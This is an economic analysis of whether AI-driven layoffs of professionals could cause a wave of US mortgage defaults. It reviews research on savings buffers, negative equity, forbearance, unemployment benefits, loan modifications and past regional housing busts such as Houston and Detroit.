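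Bayer, Ferreira and Ross (2025), in *The Risks and Rewards of Homeownership*, describe their 2016 analysis of why people who borrowed in 2006, at the peak of the market, had the highest foreclosure risk. Borrower, loan and house characteristics accounted for about half of the extra risk compared with 2008 loans, and negative equity explained only a small part. The rest included things that lenders cannot easily see when they make a loan, such as the chance that the borrower will later lose a job. Careful lending would have prevented some of the defaults on 2006 loans, but it offers less protection against a new risk to well-paid jobs.

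Ganong and Noel estimated that borrowers behave as if default were as bad as a permanent 25% cut in their spending, which helps explain why people keep paying for a house that is worth less than the debt. Part of the harm may be damage to their credit record, and part may be losing a house they are attached to.

### How many people default after losing a job

Ganong and Noel looked back at the incomes of people who had defaulted, but predicting the effect of layoffs requires starting with people who lose income and counting how many default.

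*Can't Pay or Won't Pay?* (Gerardi, Herkenhoff and colleagues, 2015) used the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a survey that has followed the same American families for decades. It covered 7,404 households with mortgages, interviewed in 2009, 2011 or 2013, and defined default as being at least two payments behind. About 3.3% of the households were in default. Unemployment was 20% among the defaulters and 5% in the whole sample, which implies that about 13% of unemployed borrowers were in default when interviewed. That is four times the rate for the whole sample, but most unemployed borrowers were not in default.

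The survey recorded spending as well as income, so Gerardi and colleagues could work out who was able to pay. They classed a mortgage as unaffordable if paying it left the household with less than a subsistence budget set by the Department of Veterans Affairs. Of the 531 households with unaffordable mortgages, 10.7% were in default. The default rate was 7.5% for those with a loan-to-value ratio (LTV) below 90% and nearly 20% for those above it. Among households that could pay without cutting their spending, only 1.4% were in default.

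Most of the households that "can't pay" were therefore making their mortgage payments. They were probably drawing on savings, borrowing or getting help from relatives, but families answered the survey only every two years, too rarely to show where the money came from.

To estimate how job loss affects default, Gerardi and colleagues compared households that had lost a job involuntarily with others. Losing a job raised the chance of default by the same amount as a 37-percentage-point drop in equity, for example from 40% of the house's value to 3%. They also estimated that negative equity increases the chance of default more for households that are short of cash. Raising the loan-to-value ratio (LTV) from 75% to 125% increased the chance from 10% to 17% for a household with little income left after the mortgage payment, and from 3% to 5% for one with plenty left.

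Their paper also has a much higher estimate of strategic default, with 38% of defaulters able to pay without cutting their spending. This is probably too high. By the same test, 33% of defaulters with an LTV below 90% could have paid, even though they had no negative equity to walk away from. Among defaulters with higher LTVs, the figure was 41%. If the 33% mostly reflects troubles that the survey missed, only the 8-point difference suggests strategic behaviour, and that is close to Ganong and Noel's 6%. Ganong and Noel also applied their method to the same survey and again found little strategic default.

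These rates allow a rough estimate of how many defaults fast layoffs would cause. In the earlier example, 5 million layoffs in a year left about 1.4 million mortgaged homes with someone out of work, assuming that the losses fell on mid-career professionals. If 13% of those households defaulted, that would be about 180,000 households, or just under 0.4% of mortgaged homes. The true number could be lower, because professionals have more savings than the average borrower and owners have more equity now than in 2009–13. It could be higher if people were out of work long enough to use up their savings. Even at twice this rate, the extra defaults would be a small fraction of those in the Great Recession.

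### How long savings last

Suppose a household has $30,000 in savings. After one earner is laid off, it spends $3,000 a month more than it receives from unemployment benefits and the partner's pay. The savings last 10 months.

If the partner also loses a job after three months and the monthly shortfall doubles to $6,000, the remaining $21,000 lasts another three and a half months. The household runs out of money after six and a half months instead of ten.

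A lasting pay cut drains savings more slowly than a job loss. Suppose the laid-off earner finds a job after six months, but the lower pay leaves the household $1,000 short each month. The remaining $12,000 lasts another year, so the money runs out 18 months after the layoff. By then both partners have jobs, so neither appears in the unemployment figures. This default is easier to avoid because the household has a year to cut its spending by $1,000 a month or sell the house, but it may do neither if it expects the earner to find another well-paid job soon.

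Whether savings are enough depends on how quickly people find work. The table gives the share of laid-off workers who would still be looking when their money ran out, assuming a constant share found a job each month.

| Monthly job-finding rate | Savings last five months | Savings last ten months |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 24% | 6% |
| 15% | 44% | 20% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% |

Savings protect borrowers well against ordinary unemployment but poorly against the loss of their occupation. If 25% of job seekers found work each month, as in early 2026, ten months of savings would carry nearly everyone through a job search. If only 5% did, as might happen to specialists in a shrinking occupation, most would run out of savings before finding work.

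Borrowers who default typically have little money saved. The median defaulter in the survey used by Gerardi and colleagues had $518 in liquid assets, such as bank deposits, compared with more than $6,000 for the median household with a mortgage. Farrell, Bhagat and Zhao (2018), in *Falling Behind*, split a sample of JPMorgan Chase customers who had defaulted into two halves by bank balance. The half with less money held about $400 on average, began missing payments in the month their income dropped, and were 90 days late three months afterwards. The other half held about $2,200 and were 90 days late after eight months. Their income had fallen by about $350 a month, so $2,200 would cover the loss for a little over six months, which roughly matches the delay.

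Farrell and colleagues also followed borrowers after they fell behind. Borrowers whose incomes recovered resumed their payments soon afterward. Among borrowers who reached 90 days late, those who missed another payment had lost 73% more income, on average, than those who fell no further behind or began to catch up. A temporary layoff and a permanent pay cut may therefore both cause a first missed payment but lead to very different numbers of foreclosures.

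Borrowers with even a small cash cushion default much less often. The JPMorgan Chase Institute's *Trading Equity for Liquidity* (2019) sorted customers by how many monthly mortgage payments they held in their accounts in January 2013. Of those with less than one payment in reserve, 3.2% defaulted during 2014, compared with 0.5% of those with three to four. That first group was a third of the sample but accounted for three quarters of the defaults. Cash also seemed to matter more than a little extra equity. The default rate was 4.2% for borrowers with a loan-to-value ratio of 91% and almost no cash, but 1.3% for those with a ratio of 93% and three to four payments saved.

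These are correlations, and the researchers thought they overstated the effect of cash alone. People who keep savings may also cut their spending sooner or have richer relatives, and some borrowers had money at other banks. Among borrowers with more than four mortgage payments in savings, the default rate was almost the same regardless of how much more they had. But the labour market was recovering in 2014, and four months of savings would be much less adequate if displaced workers took a year or two to find work.

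Savings also delay when the effects of job losses appear in mortgage delinquency data. Suppose a household with ten months of savings loses its income at the start of January. It misses its first payment in November and becomes 90 days late around the end of the following January. The New York Fed publishes its figures for that quarter in May, 16 months after the layoff.

### When a sale still repays the loan

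A borrower who runs out of savings can still avoid default by selling, if the sale raises enough. After selling costs of 6%, the couple needs a price of at least 480,000 / 0.94, or about $510,600, to repay their loan, which is where the earlier figure of 15% comes from. In general, a sale stops covering the debt once the price has fallen by

1 − LTV / 0.94

where LTV is the ratio before the fall.

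| LTV before prices fall | Fall in price at which a sale no longer repays the loan |
|---|---|
| 50% | 47% |
| 70% | 26% |
| 80% | 15% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 96.5% | Already short; the price must rise by 3% |

The last row shows a new FHA borrower who makes the minimum down payment of 3.5%. This borrower owes less than the home is worth but would still need extra cash to sell it and repay the loan.

If the couple wait to sell and miss six payments, they will owe about $14,400 more in unpaid interest, and the fall in price they can withstand will shrink from 15% to 12%, before any late fees. They will also have spent the savings that could have covered a small shortfall at the sale. Bayer and colleagues found that borrowers who fell seriously behind between 2008 and 2010 had about $70,000 of home equity on average in 2007. Those who lost their homes had lost all of it by 2013. Some of that equity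 came from the housing bubble, but selling earlier would have saved part of it.

Most American borrowers are far from this point. In late 2025, mortgage debt was a little under half the value of mortgaged homes, and around 2% of those homes were underwater. Among JPMorgan Chase's borrowers in 2011, 57% had a loan-to-value ratio of 80% or less, 24% were between 80% and 100%, and 19% were underwater. A 15% fall in prices would therefore trap far fewer owners today than in 2011.

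Recent buyers tend to have less equity than the national average because they have had little time to repay their loans or gain from rising prices. This group includes many FHA borrowers and people who bought near the peak in places where prices have since fallen, such as Florida's Gulf Coast. A professional who bought in 2015 could probably sell at a profit even after a severe local slump. If a colleague bought in 2025 with 10% down, a price fall of about 4% could leave them unable to cover the mortgage and selling costs from a sale.

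Equity protects the lender more than Ganong and Noel's 70% might suggest. They count borrowers as in default after three missed payments, and many borrowers at that point later catch up or sell. If a borrower with plenty of equity is foreclosed on, the sale will usually cover the debt. Lack of cash may be enough to cause a default, but the lender normally loses money only if the house is also worth too little to repay the loan.

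### Who is falling behind in 2026

Mortgage delinquencies have been rising for several years, mostly in poorer areas. In the quarter of ZIP codes with the lowest incomes, the share of mortgage balances becoming seriously delinquent in a year rose from about 0.5% in 2021 to nearly 3% in late 2025, according to Liberty Street Economics. New York Fed figures put the national rate at 1.52% in the second quarter of 2026, up from 1.29% a year earlier.

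More borrowers who fall behind also seem to be failing to catch up. The share of loans at least 90 days late or in foreclosure rose for the fifth straight quarter in the third quarter of 2026, to 0.51 percentage points above its level a year earlier, according to Mortgage Bankers Association figures reported by McBride. The overall delinquency rate rose less, by 0.43 points, so the increase was mainly in loans that were already far behind. The foreclosure rate on loans backed by the Department of Veterans Affairs reached 1.06%, its highest since late 2016. The total number of foreclosures is still modest. The New York Fed counted about 55,000 people with a new foreclosure on their credit reports in the second quarter, slightly fewer than in the first.

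Marina Walsh, the association's head of industry analysis, pointed to wages that lag behind prices, a falling savings rate and growing balances on other debts. All of these leave households short of cash, which fits the cash-flow explanation. But borrowers with government-backed loans also tend to have the least equity, so the same figures fit the double-trigger explanation nearly as well. Neither explanation requires AI, and most of the people falling behind are not the well-paid professionals in the scenario.

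### Whether prime borrowers would hide the strain

In Citrini Research's scenario, displaced professionals keep their mortgages current for a while with savings and other borrowing, including home equity lines of credit (HELOCs), which let owners borrow against their homes as needed.

Evidence on individual borrowers shows that people with savings delay default, and that most households that appear unable to pay keep paying for a while. But a high income does not guarantee a delay. Farrell and colleagues found that the best-paid quarter of defaulters, who had earned more than $110,000 a year on average when they took out their loans, began to miss payments within one or two months of losing income. The lowest-paid quarter, who had earned $86,000 less, did so just as quickly. The sample includes only people who defaulted, so it leaves out high earners whose savings carried them through. Still,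 some well-paid people evidently spend nearly all their income. If AI displaced large numbers of professionals, the first missed payments in expensive neighbourhoods should appear within months, even if most of the defaults came later.

HELOCs are also less useful in an emergency than the scenario implies. An owner can draw on a credit line that is already open, but a bank will rarely open a new one for somebody who has just lost a salary. Ganong and Noel give this as one reason why people with home equity default.

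The 2026 figures for other debts do not fit Citrini's order of events. If borrowers were protecting their mortgages at the expense of everything else, trouble should appear on cards and HELOCs first. In the second quarter, the rate at which balances became seriously delinquent rose from a year earlier for mortgages, but it was unchanged at 1.15% for HELOCs and barely moved for cards, from 6.93% to 6.97%. Derby reported that in the third quarter, early delinquency increased for mortgages, while fewer card balances became seriously delinquent.

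This is evidence against widespread hidden strain, but not strong evidence, because someone who borrows $40,000 on a HELOC and makes the minimum payments is not delinquent, and retirement account withdrawals do not appear on credit reports. A proper test would track the balances and withdrawals of high earners who had lost their jobs. The falling savings rate and rising card balances are consistent with Citrini's account, but they would also appear if ordinary households were struggling with higher prices.

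Because of this delay, the latest mortgage data may not yet show the effects of recent layoffs. The published figures run to the end of September 2026. By then, a household with ten months of savings that lost its income after about September 2025 would not yet have been 90 days late. Labour-market figures are a better guide to these more recent layoffs, which have so far been low.

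## What benefits, forbearance and lower interest rates can prevent

A homeowner who has lost a salary may be short of cash, short of equity, or both, and most forms of relief help with only one of these. Unemployment benefits add cash. Forbearance, an agreement that lets a borrower pause or reduce payments and make them up later, frees cash for some months but doesn't shrink the debt. A loan modification permanently changes the terms to make each payment smaller, usually by cutting the interest rate or adding years to the loan. Forgiving part of the principal, the sum still owed, reduces the debt but may not lower the monthly payment. When market interest rates fall, payments on adjustable-rate loans fall automatically, but a borrower with a fixed rate has to refinance to benefit, taking out a cheaper loan to pay off the old one.

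Lack of cash seems to cause most defaults, so benefits and smaller payments should prevent more foreclosures than debt forgiveness does. The United States tried all of these measures between 2008 and 2021, so there is fairly good evidence on this.

### Cutting payments compared with cutting debt

The main federal programme for modifying loans after 2008 was the Home Affordable Modification Program (HAMP). It lowered a borrower's payments until they reached 31% of income, according to Equitable Growth's *How not to help distressed mortgage borrowers*. In *Liquidity vs. Wealth in Household Debt Obligations*, Ganong and Noel (2018) used two quirks in HAMP's rules to separate the effect of a smaller debt from that of a smaller payment.

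Underwater borrowers could receive one of two HAMP modifications. Both cut payments by the same amount for five years, but one also forgave an average of $67,000 in principal. Servicers, the companies that collect payments for a loan's owner, used a standard formula to work out which version would cost investors less. Borrowers for whom the formula narrowly favoured forgiveness were 41 percentage points more likely to get it than those for whom it narrowly favoured the other version, and had about $30,000 more forgiven, but the two groups defaulted equally often. Even at the most favourable end of the margin of error, the government spent $556,000 for each foreclosure it avoided.

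HAMP's other quirk was that it accepted only borrowers whose payments were above 31% of income, which was also its target. Borrowers just above 31% therefore received small payment cuts. Those just below it did not qualify, and private lenders cut their payments by 18 percentage points more, mainly by spreading repayment over more years. The present value of what they owed hardly changed, but their default rate was 6 points lower than the 32% rate among borrowers with small cuts.

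Reducing payments clearly worked better than reducing debt, although about a quarter of the borrowers with the larger payment cuts still defaulted. The result on forgiveness is limited because most borrowers who received it still owed slightly more than their homes were worth, so they couldn't sell and repay. Forgiving enough debt to make a sale possible might have prevented more foreclosures, and a sale may be the realistic option for a professional whose old salary is not coming back.

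### Unemployment benefits as mortgage protection

Each American state sets its own unemployment benefits, typically about half of the worker's previous wage up to a weekly cap, for a limited number of weeks. In 2011 the most a worker could collect in regular benefits ranged from about $6,000 in Mississippi to $28,000 in Massachusetts. *Positive Externalities of Social Insurance* (Hsu, Matsa and Melzer, 2014) uses these differences to test whether benefits prevent mortgage delinquency. It compares laid-off homeowners with employed ones in household surveys from 1991 to 2011, as states raised their maximums at different times. An extra $3,600 in maximum benefits lowered delinquency among laid-off homeowners by 0.9 percentage points and made no difference among those who had kept their jobs, as one would expect if the benefits themselves were responsible.

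Congress also paid for extra weeks of unemployment benefits during the Great Recession. *Home security* (AEA, 2018) reports Hsu and colleagues' published estimate that these extensions prevented more than 1.3 million foreclosures between 2008 and 2013, two-thirds more than the federal loan-modification programme, HAMP, and its sister refinancing programme combined. In the 2014 draft of their study, the effect held even for borrowers who owed more than 120% of their home's value.

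Kessler (2019), in *Does Unemployment Insurance Stabilize the Housing Market?*, reworked the data and found that benefits tended to rise where the economy was doing well, because 32 states (counting Washington, DC) had laws in 2003 tying the maximum weekly benefit to average wages. Laid-off workers in those places may have kept up their payments because jobs were easier to find. After Kessler adjusted for this, the estimated effect shrank by 64% for regular benefits and by 42% for the federal extensions, and neither estimate could be distinguished from zero. If the foreclosure total also shrank by 42%, it would be about 750,000, with a wide margin of error.

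One of Hsu and colleagues' tests is less open to this objection. It compared laid-off workers in the same state and year whose past earnings entitled them to different maximum benefits, and it gave similar results. Benefits very probably do prevent foreclosures, but the figure of 1.3 million is too uncertain to use in a forecast.

### Adjustable loans when rates fell

*Payment Size, Negative Equity, and Mortgage Default* (Fuster and Willen, 2012) studies adjustable-rate mortgages whose rate stayed fixed for some years and then followed the market. Many reset after 2008, when market rates had fallen sharply, which lowered the borrowers' payments. Borrowers didn't have to apply or qualify for the reduction, so the comparison doesn't depend on who was organised enough to ask for help.

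On loans that reset after five years, the monthly chance of becoming 60 days late dropped from 1.7% three months before the reset to 0.5% three months after it. Similar loans with a later reset date showed no drop. After further adjustments, Fuster and Willen estimated that halving the payment reduced the rate of new delinquencies by about 55%, about as much as lowering a borrower's total loan-to-value ratio from 145% to 95%. Borrowers who were already behind became about twice as likely to catch up.

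These borrowers were paying only interest, so a cut of 3 percentage points halved their payments. The couple who owe $480,000 have an ordinary 30-year loan, and a cut from 6% to 3% would lower their monthly payment by 30%, from $2,880 to about $2,020. In *Interest rate pass-through*, Di Maggio, Kermani and colleagues (2017) found that when rates fell, places with more adjustable-rate loans had fewer defaults, relative to other places, and that house prices and employment rose there. Lower payments may therefore have slowed the cascade as well as helping individual borrowers.

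### Forbearance in 2020

US unemployment rose to nearly 15% in the spring of 2020, but the country did not have the second foreclosure crisis that would have been expected from the usual relationship between unemployment and default.

Congress passed the CARES Act on 27 March 2020. It let borrowers with federally backed mortgages, which made up about 65% to 70% of the market, pause payments for up to a year, later extended to 18 months. They only had to state, without proof, that the pandemic had caused them hardship. Lenders had to report paused loans as current to the credit bureaus, and a ban on foreclosures lasted until the end of July 2021. At the peak in May 2020, more than 4 million mortgages, about 8% of the total, were in forbearance, according to Freddie Mac figures reported by ABA Banking Journal (2020).

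*Government and Private Household Debt Relief during COVID-19* (Cherry, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) used credit records and local economic conditions to predict how many mortgages would have defaulted without relief. The predicted rate peaked at 6.8%, but the actual rate averaged below 2%, a gap of 1.5 to 2.5 million defaults. Part of that gap arose because borrowers in forbearance were recorded as current even if they had stopped paying. *Why is the Default Rate So Low?* (Dettling and Lambie-Hanson, 2021) added borrowers in forbearance to those who were delinquent and found that the total followed unemployment closely. Many people stopped paying, but few of them went on to lose their homes.

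Most borrowers left forbearance without much trouble. *Lessons Learned from Mortgage Borrower Policies and Outcomes during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Gerardi, Lambie-Hanson and Willen, 2022) compiles industry data showing that loans entered forbearance about 5 million times and that about 1 million remained in it by October 2021. Many borrowers had enrolled only as a precaution and missed no payments. Others repaid a few missed months. The largest group moved the arrears to the end of the loan, modified the loan, or did both.

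### Why so few foreclosures followed

Gerardi and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these policies by tracking national mortgage payments as a share of disposable income. Lost earnings alone would have raised this share by about 0.2 percentage points. Forbearance lowered it by about 0.2 points at first, but this effect faded. Lower interest rates had a similar total effect, but more slowly. Income support, mainly larger unemployment benefits and payments to households, lowered the share more than those two combined in all but one quarter. A year later, the share was 0.55 points lower, and they concluded that either forbearance or income support alone would have offset the lost earnings.

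This is a national average that counts a cheque to someone who still has a job the same as one to a laid-off homeowner. It cannot show how many foreclosures each policy prevented. County data partly support the ranking. Dettling and Lambie-Hanson found that in counties where income support was one standard deviation more generous, the share of borrowers not paying in full was about 2 percentage points lower. The share of mortgages covered by the federal forbearance mandate made no clear difference, perhaps because lenders offered payment pauses on other loans too.

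The best evidence on the effect of forbearance itself comes from comparing loans just under and just over the size limit for federal backing. Only those under the limit carried a legal right to pause payments. Cherry and colleagues found that this right raised the share of loans in forbearance by 1.6 percentage points, or about a third, and that the shortfall in defaults was 0.7 points larger among loans that had it. That is roughly one fewer default for every two additional pauses, although the labelling problem also applies here.

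Rising house prices also helped. Prices rose 6.7% between February and October 2020, and the share of mortgaged homes with negative equity fell from 3.7% to 3.0%. An owner who couldn't resume payments could usually sell the home and repay the loan, so negative equity, the second half of the double trigger, was missing. Forbearance kept forced sales off the market, which may have contributed to the rise in prices.

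Quick rehiring is the hardest factor to measure because it happened nearly everywhere at once. Almost all the new missed payments came within two or three months. White unemployment fell from 14.1% in April to 7.0% by September, though Black unemployment was still close to 10% the following March. Most borrowers needed only a few months of help. Gerardi and colleagues warned that forbearance might work less well in a crisis without a fast recovery and rising prices.

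### The rules in 2026

The ordinary rules now allow forbearance for as long as the CARES Act first did, but with more checks. Since 1 May 2026, Fannie Mae's *Updates to retention workout options and disaster-related foreclosure proceedings policy* (2026) has allowed servicers to grant forbearance for up to three months at a time and 12 months in total. Anything longer needs Fannie Mae's written approval. Freddie Mac's *Servicing Updates* (2026) introduced the same three-month limit on each grant, down from six months. Servicers must also now classify a borrower's hardship as temporary or permanent and choose relief to match.

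After forbearance ends, the borrower has to make up the missed payments all at once, in instalments added to the normal payment for up to a year, or at the end of the loan. If the normal payment is no longer affordable, the servicer can offer a Flex Modification. Fannie Mae's *Options after a forbearance plan or resolved hardship* describes how the servicer adds the arrears to the balance and may then lower the interest rate, extend the loan to 40 years and defer part of the principal. *GSEs Update Flex Modification Terms* (Hollier, 2024) reports that the servicer works through these steps until the payment of principal and interest is 20% lower.

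FHA loans have their own relief system, and its main tool is the partial claim. The FHA pays the arrears, and the borrower owes it that amount as an interest-free second loan, due when they sell the home or pay off the mortgage. Since February 2026, a borrower can get only one permanent form of relief in 24 months and must first make three trial payments. Lenders decide what relief to offer on jumbo loans.

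Nobody has tried these rules in a large wave of job losses. FHFA (2026), the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, counted 4,011 forbearance plans and 7,083 deferrals of missed payments at the two companies in February. Reviewing millions of borrowers every three months would be far more work, and servicers may need a lot of cash to get through it. Congress would have to pass a new law to let borrowers simply declare hardship again.

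### If the old salary doesn't come back

Benefits protect high earners least. In a typical recession, they replace about 40% of a worker's old pay. In 2020 Congress added $600 a week, and most unemployed workers received more than they had earned before, but $600 is only 17% of the weekly pay of someone on $180,000. At the 2011 maximums, regular benefits collected until they ran out would cover two of the couple's mortgage payments in Mississippi and nearly ten in Massachusetts, if all the money went to the mortgage.

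Forbearance reaches people whom income-based help leaves out. In 2020–21, borrowers with above-median incomes received about 55% of the relief in dollars. Suppose a household has ten months of savings and can also pause its mortgage for a year, which lets it hold out for about 22 months. If 15% of job seekers find work each month, the share of such households that run out of money before finding work falls from 20% to 3% with forbearance. If only 5% find work each month, the share falls from 60% to 32%. In that case, about a third would still be out of work when the help ended, and some of the others would have taken much worse jobs.

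A pause also reduces the owner's equity. After a year without payments, the couple would owe about $29,000 more, and house prices would have to fall only about 10%, rather than 15%, before a sale no longer covered the debt. This hardly mattered in 2020 because prices were rising. If prices were falling, an owner who paused for a year and then sold could end up worse off than one who sold immediately. Lenders may also be less patient with displaced professionals than they were with borrowers in 2020. Cherry and colleagues suggested that private lenders gave relief so freely then partly because they expected the shock to pass.

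A modification suits a lasting pay cut better, though its help is limited. The table shows how cutting the couple's monthly payment by 20%, from $2,880 to about $2,300, would affect them at various new incomes.

| New household income | Share of income before modification | Share after modification |
|---|---|---|
| $135,000 | 26% | 20% |
| $90,000 | 38% | 31% |
| $45,000 | 77% | 61% |

If HAMP's target of 31% of income is a fair guide to what people can afford, a standard modification is enough for a household whose income falls from $180,000 to $90,000, but not for one whose income falls to $45,000. At $45,000, 31% of income is about $1,160 a month. To reduce the payment to that amount over a 40-year term, after a year of arrears, the lender would have to cut the interest rate to about 0.5%. Few lenders would do that for a borrower who could sell the house instead.

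For such households, the useful help is probably time to sell in an orderly way. Freddie Mac has made this easier for short sales, in which the lender accepts less than the full debt. If a borrower with an eligible hardship wants to leave the house, the servicer can now consider a short sale without first looking for a way to keep them there. This avoids a foreclosure, but the house still goes on the market.

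### Interest rates in late 2026

In 2020 the Federal Reserve cut its main rate to almost zero within two weeks and bought mortgage-backed securities, which pushed mortgage rates down to record lows. This would be harder to repeat now. Mortgage rates rose sharply in July and August 2026 and were above 7% in October, when the Fed was leaning towards further increases (Sen, *What a Bad 2027 for Housing Would Look Like*, 2026). Consumer prices were rising faster than wages. Economists still expected a rate rise even after employers cut jobs in November (Global News, *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike*, 2026).

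High rates leave more room for cuts than there was in 2020, and mass layoffs would probably bring inflation down, but mortgage rates may be slow to fall. Sen pointed to the summer of 2001, when the economy was in recession and technology shares had been falling for 15 months, yet 30-year mortgage rates were still around 7%. They took another two years to fall to 5.25%.

Lower rates would do little directly for most displaced borrowers. Someone who fixed their mortgage at 3% in 2021 gains nothing from a fall to 6%, and someone without a salary will struggle to qualify for a new loan at any rate. Even in 2020, refinancing mostly helped people who were not in trouble. The typical refinance saved about $280 a month, but higher-income borrowers were about twice as likely to refinance as those on low or moderate incomes. Borrowers in forbearance had to leave it and make three payments in a row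 before refinancing.

Lower rates may matter more indirectly, by letting buyers borrow more. If rates fall from 7.25% to 6%, a buyer who can pay $2,880 a month can borrow about $480,000 instead of $422,000, which would support the price that a displaced owner gets for the house. The low fixed rates that many Americans already have also protect them, because a small payment is easier to cover from savings or a partner's wage.

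### Fixed and variable loans in other countries

Long-term fixed-rate mortgages are unusual outside the United States. At the end of 2013, 85% of American mortgages had fixed rates, and Fuster and Willen knew of only one other country, Denmark, with a comparable share of long-term fixed-rate loans. Most British borrowers fix their rate for two to five years and then move to a new one, and most Australians pay a variable rate.

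If the couple had a variable-rate loan, a cut of 2 percentage points would lower their payment by 20%, to about $2,290. A Flex Modification aims for the same reduction, but with a rate cut they wouldn't have to apply or prove hardship. Australian borrowers would get this relief within weeks or months of a cut. British borrowers would get it when their current fixed-rate period ended, which could be next month or years away.

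The same loans are riskier if rates rise. An increase of 2 percentage points would take the couple's payment to about $3,520, and borrowers can do little to avoid the higher payments. *Interest Rate Pass-Through With Adjustable Rate Mortgages* studied Portugal, where over 92% of mortgages follow a market rate. It found that renegotiating, switching lender and repaying early offset only about 17% of the increase in payments that the rate rises of 2022 and 2023 would otherwise have caused.

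Fuster and Willen noted that the United States as a whole had avoided falling house prices combined with rising rates since at least the 1970s, though some regions had experienced both together. Job losses from AI during a period of stubborn inflation could produce that combination. Homeowners who lost their jobs in Australia, and those in Britain whose fixed-rate period was ending, would then face larger payments just as their incomes fell, while most Americans would keep paying the same amount.

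## How concentrated job losses lower local house prices

House prices can fall before any laid-off owner misses a payment, because layoffs reduce the number of people able and willing to buy. Suppose 4,000 owners sell and 4,000 households buy in a city in a normal year, and then a large employer cuts staff. Four hundred would-be buyers lose their incomes, another 600 still have jobs but decide to wait, and 300 extra owners put their houses up for sale because they want to leave. There are now 4,300 houses for sale and 3,000 buyers, so prices have to fall until more people want to buy or some sellers take their houses off the market.

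The prices of the few houses that sell set the value of all the others. An owner with a secure job and no plan to move loses as much equity on paper as the neighbour who sells. A local slump in house prices therefore raises the loan-to-value ratio (LTV) of almost every mortgage in the city.

Washington, DC, has been through the first of these steps since the federal government began cutting its workforce in 2025. One estate agent told Talking Points Memo that at least six buyers had cancelled contracts in early 2026 because they had lost their jobs or feared losing them. In a survey of local agents reported by RISMedia, 43% said the cuts had led more people to sell and 3% said the cuts had led more people to buy. Another agent told Fortune (2025) that many of the laid-off sellers planned to leave the area.

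### Why the price takes most of the adjustment

Builders can put up a house in months, but it lasts for decades. *Urban Decline and Durable Housing* (Glaeser and Gyourko, 2005) uses this difference to explain how cities grow and decline. In its model, when demand to live in a city rises, builders add houses at roughly construction cost, so the population grows and prices change little. When demand falls, the houses remain, and prices drop until people are willing to live in them.

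Data from 321 American cities between 1970 and 2000 fit the model. Among shrinking cities, each additional percentage point of population lost over a decade was associated with a further 1.8-point fall in inflation-adjusted house prices. Among growing cities, each additional point of population growth was associated with a rise of only 0.23 points. Glaeser and Gyourko do not claim that population loss caused the lower prices, since a weak local economy causes both.

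Limits on building can make the fall larger or smaller. A city that builds freely may keep building after demand has turned, which leaves it with a surplus of houses. If the city is still growing, though, builders can stop and newcomers will fill the empty houses in time. San Francisco builds too little for a pause to help much. *The Economic Implications of Housing Supply* (Glaeser and Gyourko, 2018) describes how tight regulation there lets extra demand push prices far above the cost of building. Most of that premium is the price of access to well-paid work, and it could shrink a lot if the work disappeared.

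Migration mostly affects how fast prices fall. Each family that leaves removes a possible buyer and often adds a house to the market. *The Incidence of Local Labor Demand Shocks* (Notowidigdo, 2020) found that less-skilled workers are less likely to leave after a local slump. Its model gives three possible reasons: benefits replace more of their lost pay, cheaper housing matters more to their budgets, and moving may cost them more. Displaced professionals should leave more readily, which would make prices fall faster, but moving for work requires jobs elsewhere. When oil workers left Texas in 1986, national unemployment was falling. If AI displaced programmers everywhere at once, fewer would move for a new job, though some would still leave San Francisco for a cheaper house.

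Owners' reluctance to accept a low price slows the fall in house prices. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, noted in 2005 that owners who can still pay their mortgages can usually take the house off the market. Sales therefore tend to drop before prices do. Some Houston sellers interviewed by the Los Angeles Times (1985) had been trying to sell for several years. Mass layoffs weaken this effect because owners without income can't wait indefinitely.

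### Cities that lost their main source of work

The FDIC's *U.S. Home Prices* (2005) found 21 metropolitan areas where prices fell by at least 15% within five years at some point between 1978 and 2003. A 15% fall is also the point at which the couple in the running example could no longer sell and repay their loan. All 21 areas had suffered a blow to local employment. Some had not had a boom first, and only 9 of the 54 booms before 1998 led to a bust of this size within five years. The count of 21 is probably too low, because price data for the 1980s cover little more than a third of the areas.

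These falls are in dollars. Adjusted for inflation, prices fell by 15% in 142 areas. The difference matters because borrowers owe a fixed number of dollars. At the inflation rate of late 2026, 3.7%, houses could lose 15% of their real value over five years and still sell for about 2% more than before. A slow decline in real prices during inflation may therefore do very little damage to mortgages.

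Oil prices peaked in 1981, and Houston employers laid off 160,000 workers over the next two years, but builders kept putting up homes at a record pace. Oil prices collapsed in 1986, and by early 1987 one in six homes in the city stood empty, according to the FDIC's *Banking Problems in the Southwest*. Houston lost one job in eight between 1982 and 1987 (Los Angeles Times, 1991). Its median resale price fell 23% between 1983 and 1988, while the national median rose 27%. Houston house prices did not regain their 1983 level until 1997, according to an index quoted by the columnist Scott Burns.

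Many owners stopped paying their mortgages. In some suburbs prices fell by more than half, and in some communities over 60% of homes went into foreclosure. The FDIC describes owners who simply walked away. Many of them had presumably lost their incomes, but nobody at the time could match defaults to bank records, as Ganong and Noel later did, to tell how many defaults were strategic. Texas also lost 425 commercial banks during the decade. Loans for oil and commercial property caused most of those failures, so they are poor evidence of how much home loans alone can harm banks.

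Even this bust was fairly slow. Houston's median price fell by about 5% a year, so the couple would have had around three years before a sale no longer covered their debt. The worst case the FDIC found was Lafayette, Louisiana, where prices fell 40% in five years, or about 10% a year. Citrini Research's scenario has San Francisco prices falling 11% in one year, so it assumes a large and wealthy city would fall as fast as the worst-hit oil town.

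Detroit's population fell from about 1.85 million in 1950 to about 950,000 in 2000, shrinking every decade as carmakers and their suppliers moved or automated. Many of its houses came to sell for less than they would cost to build. Glaeser and Gyourko found that a city that lost an extra 1% of its people in one decade tended to lose an extra 1% in the next. For most of this time, Detroit's decline was slow enough for borrowers to pay down their loans as values slipped. Then Michigan lost more than one job in six between 2000 and 2009, and house prices in the Detroit area fell by roughly half from their peak around 2006. Foreclosures soared, but subprime lending was collapsing at the same time, so job losses were not the only cause.

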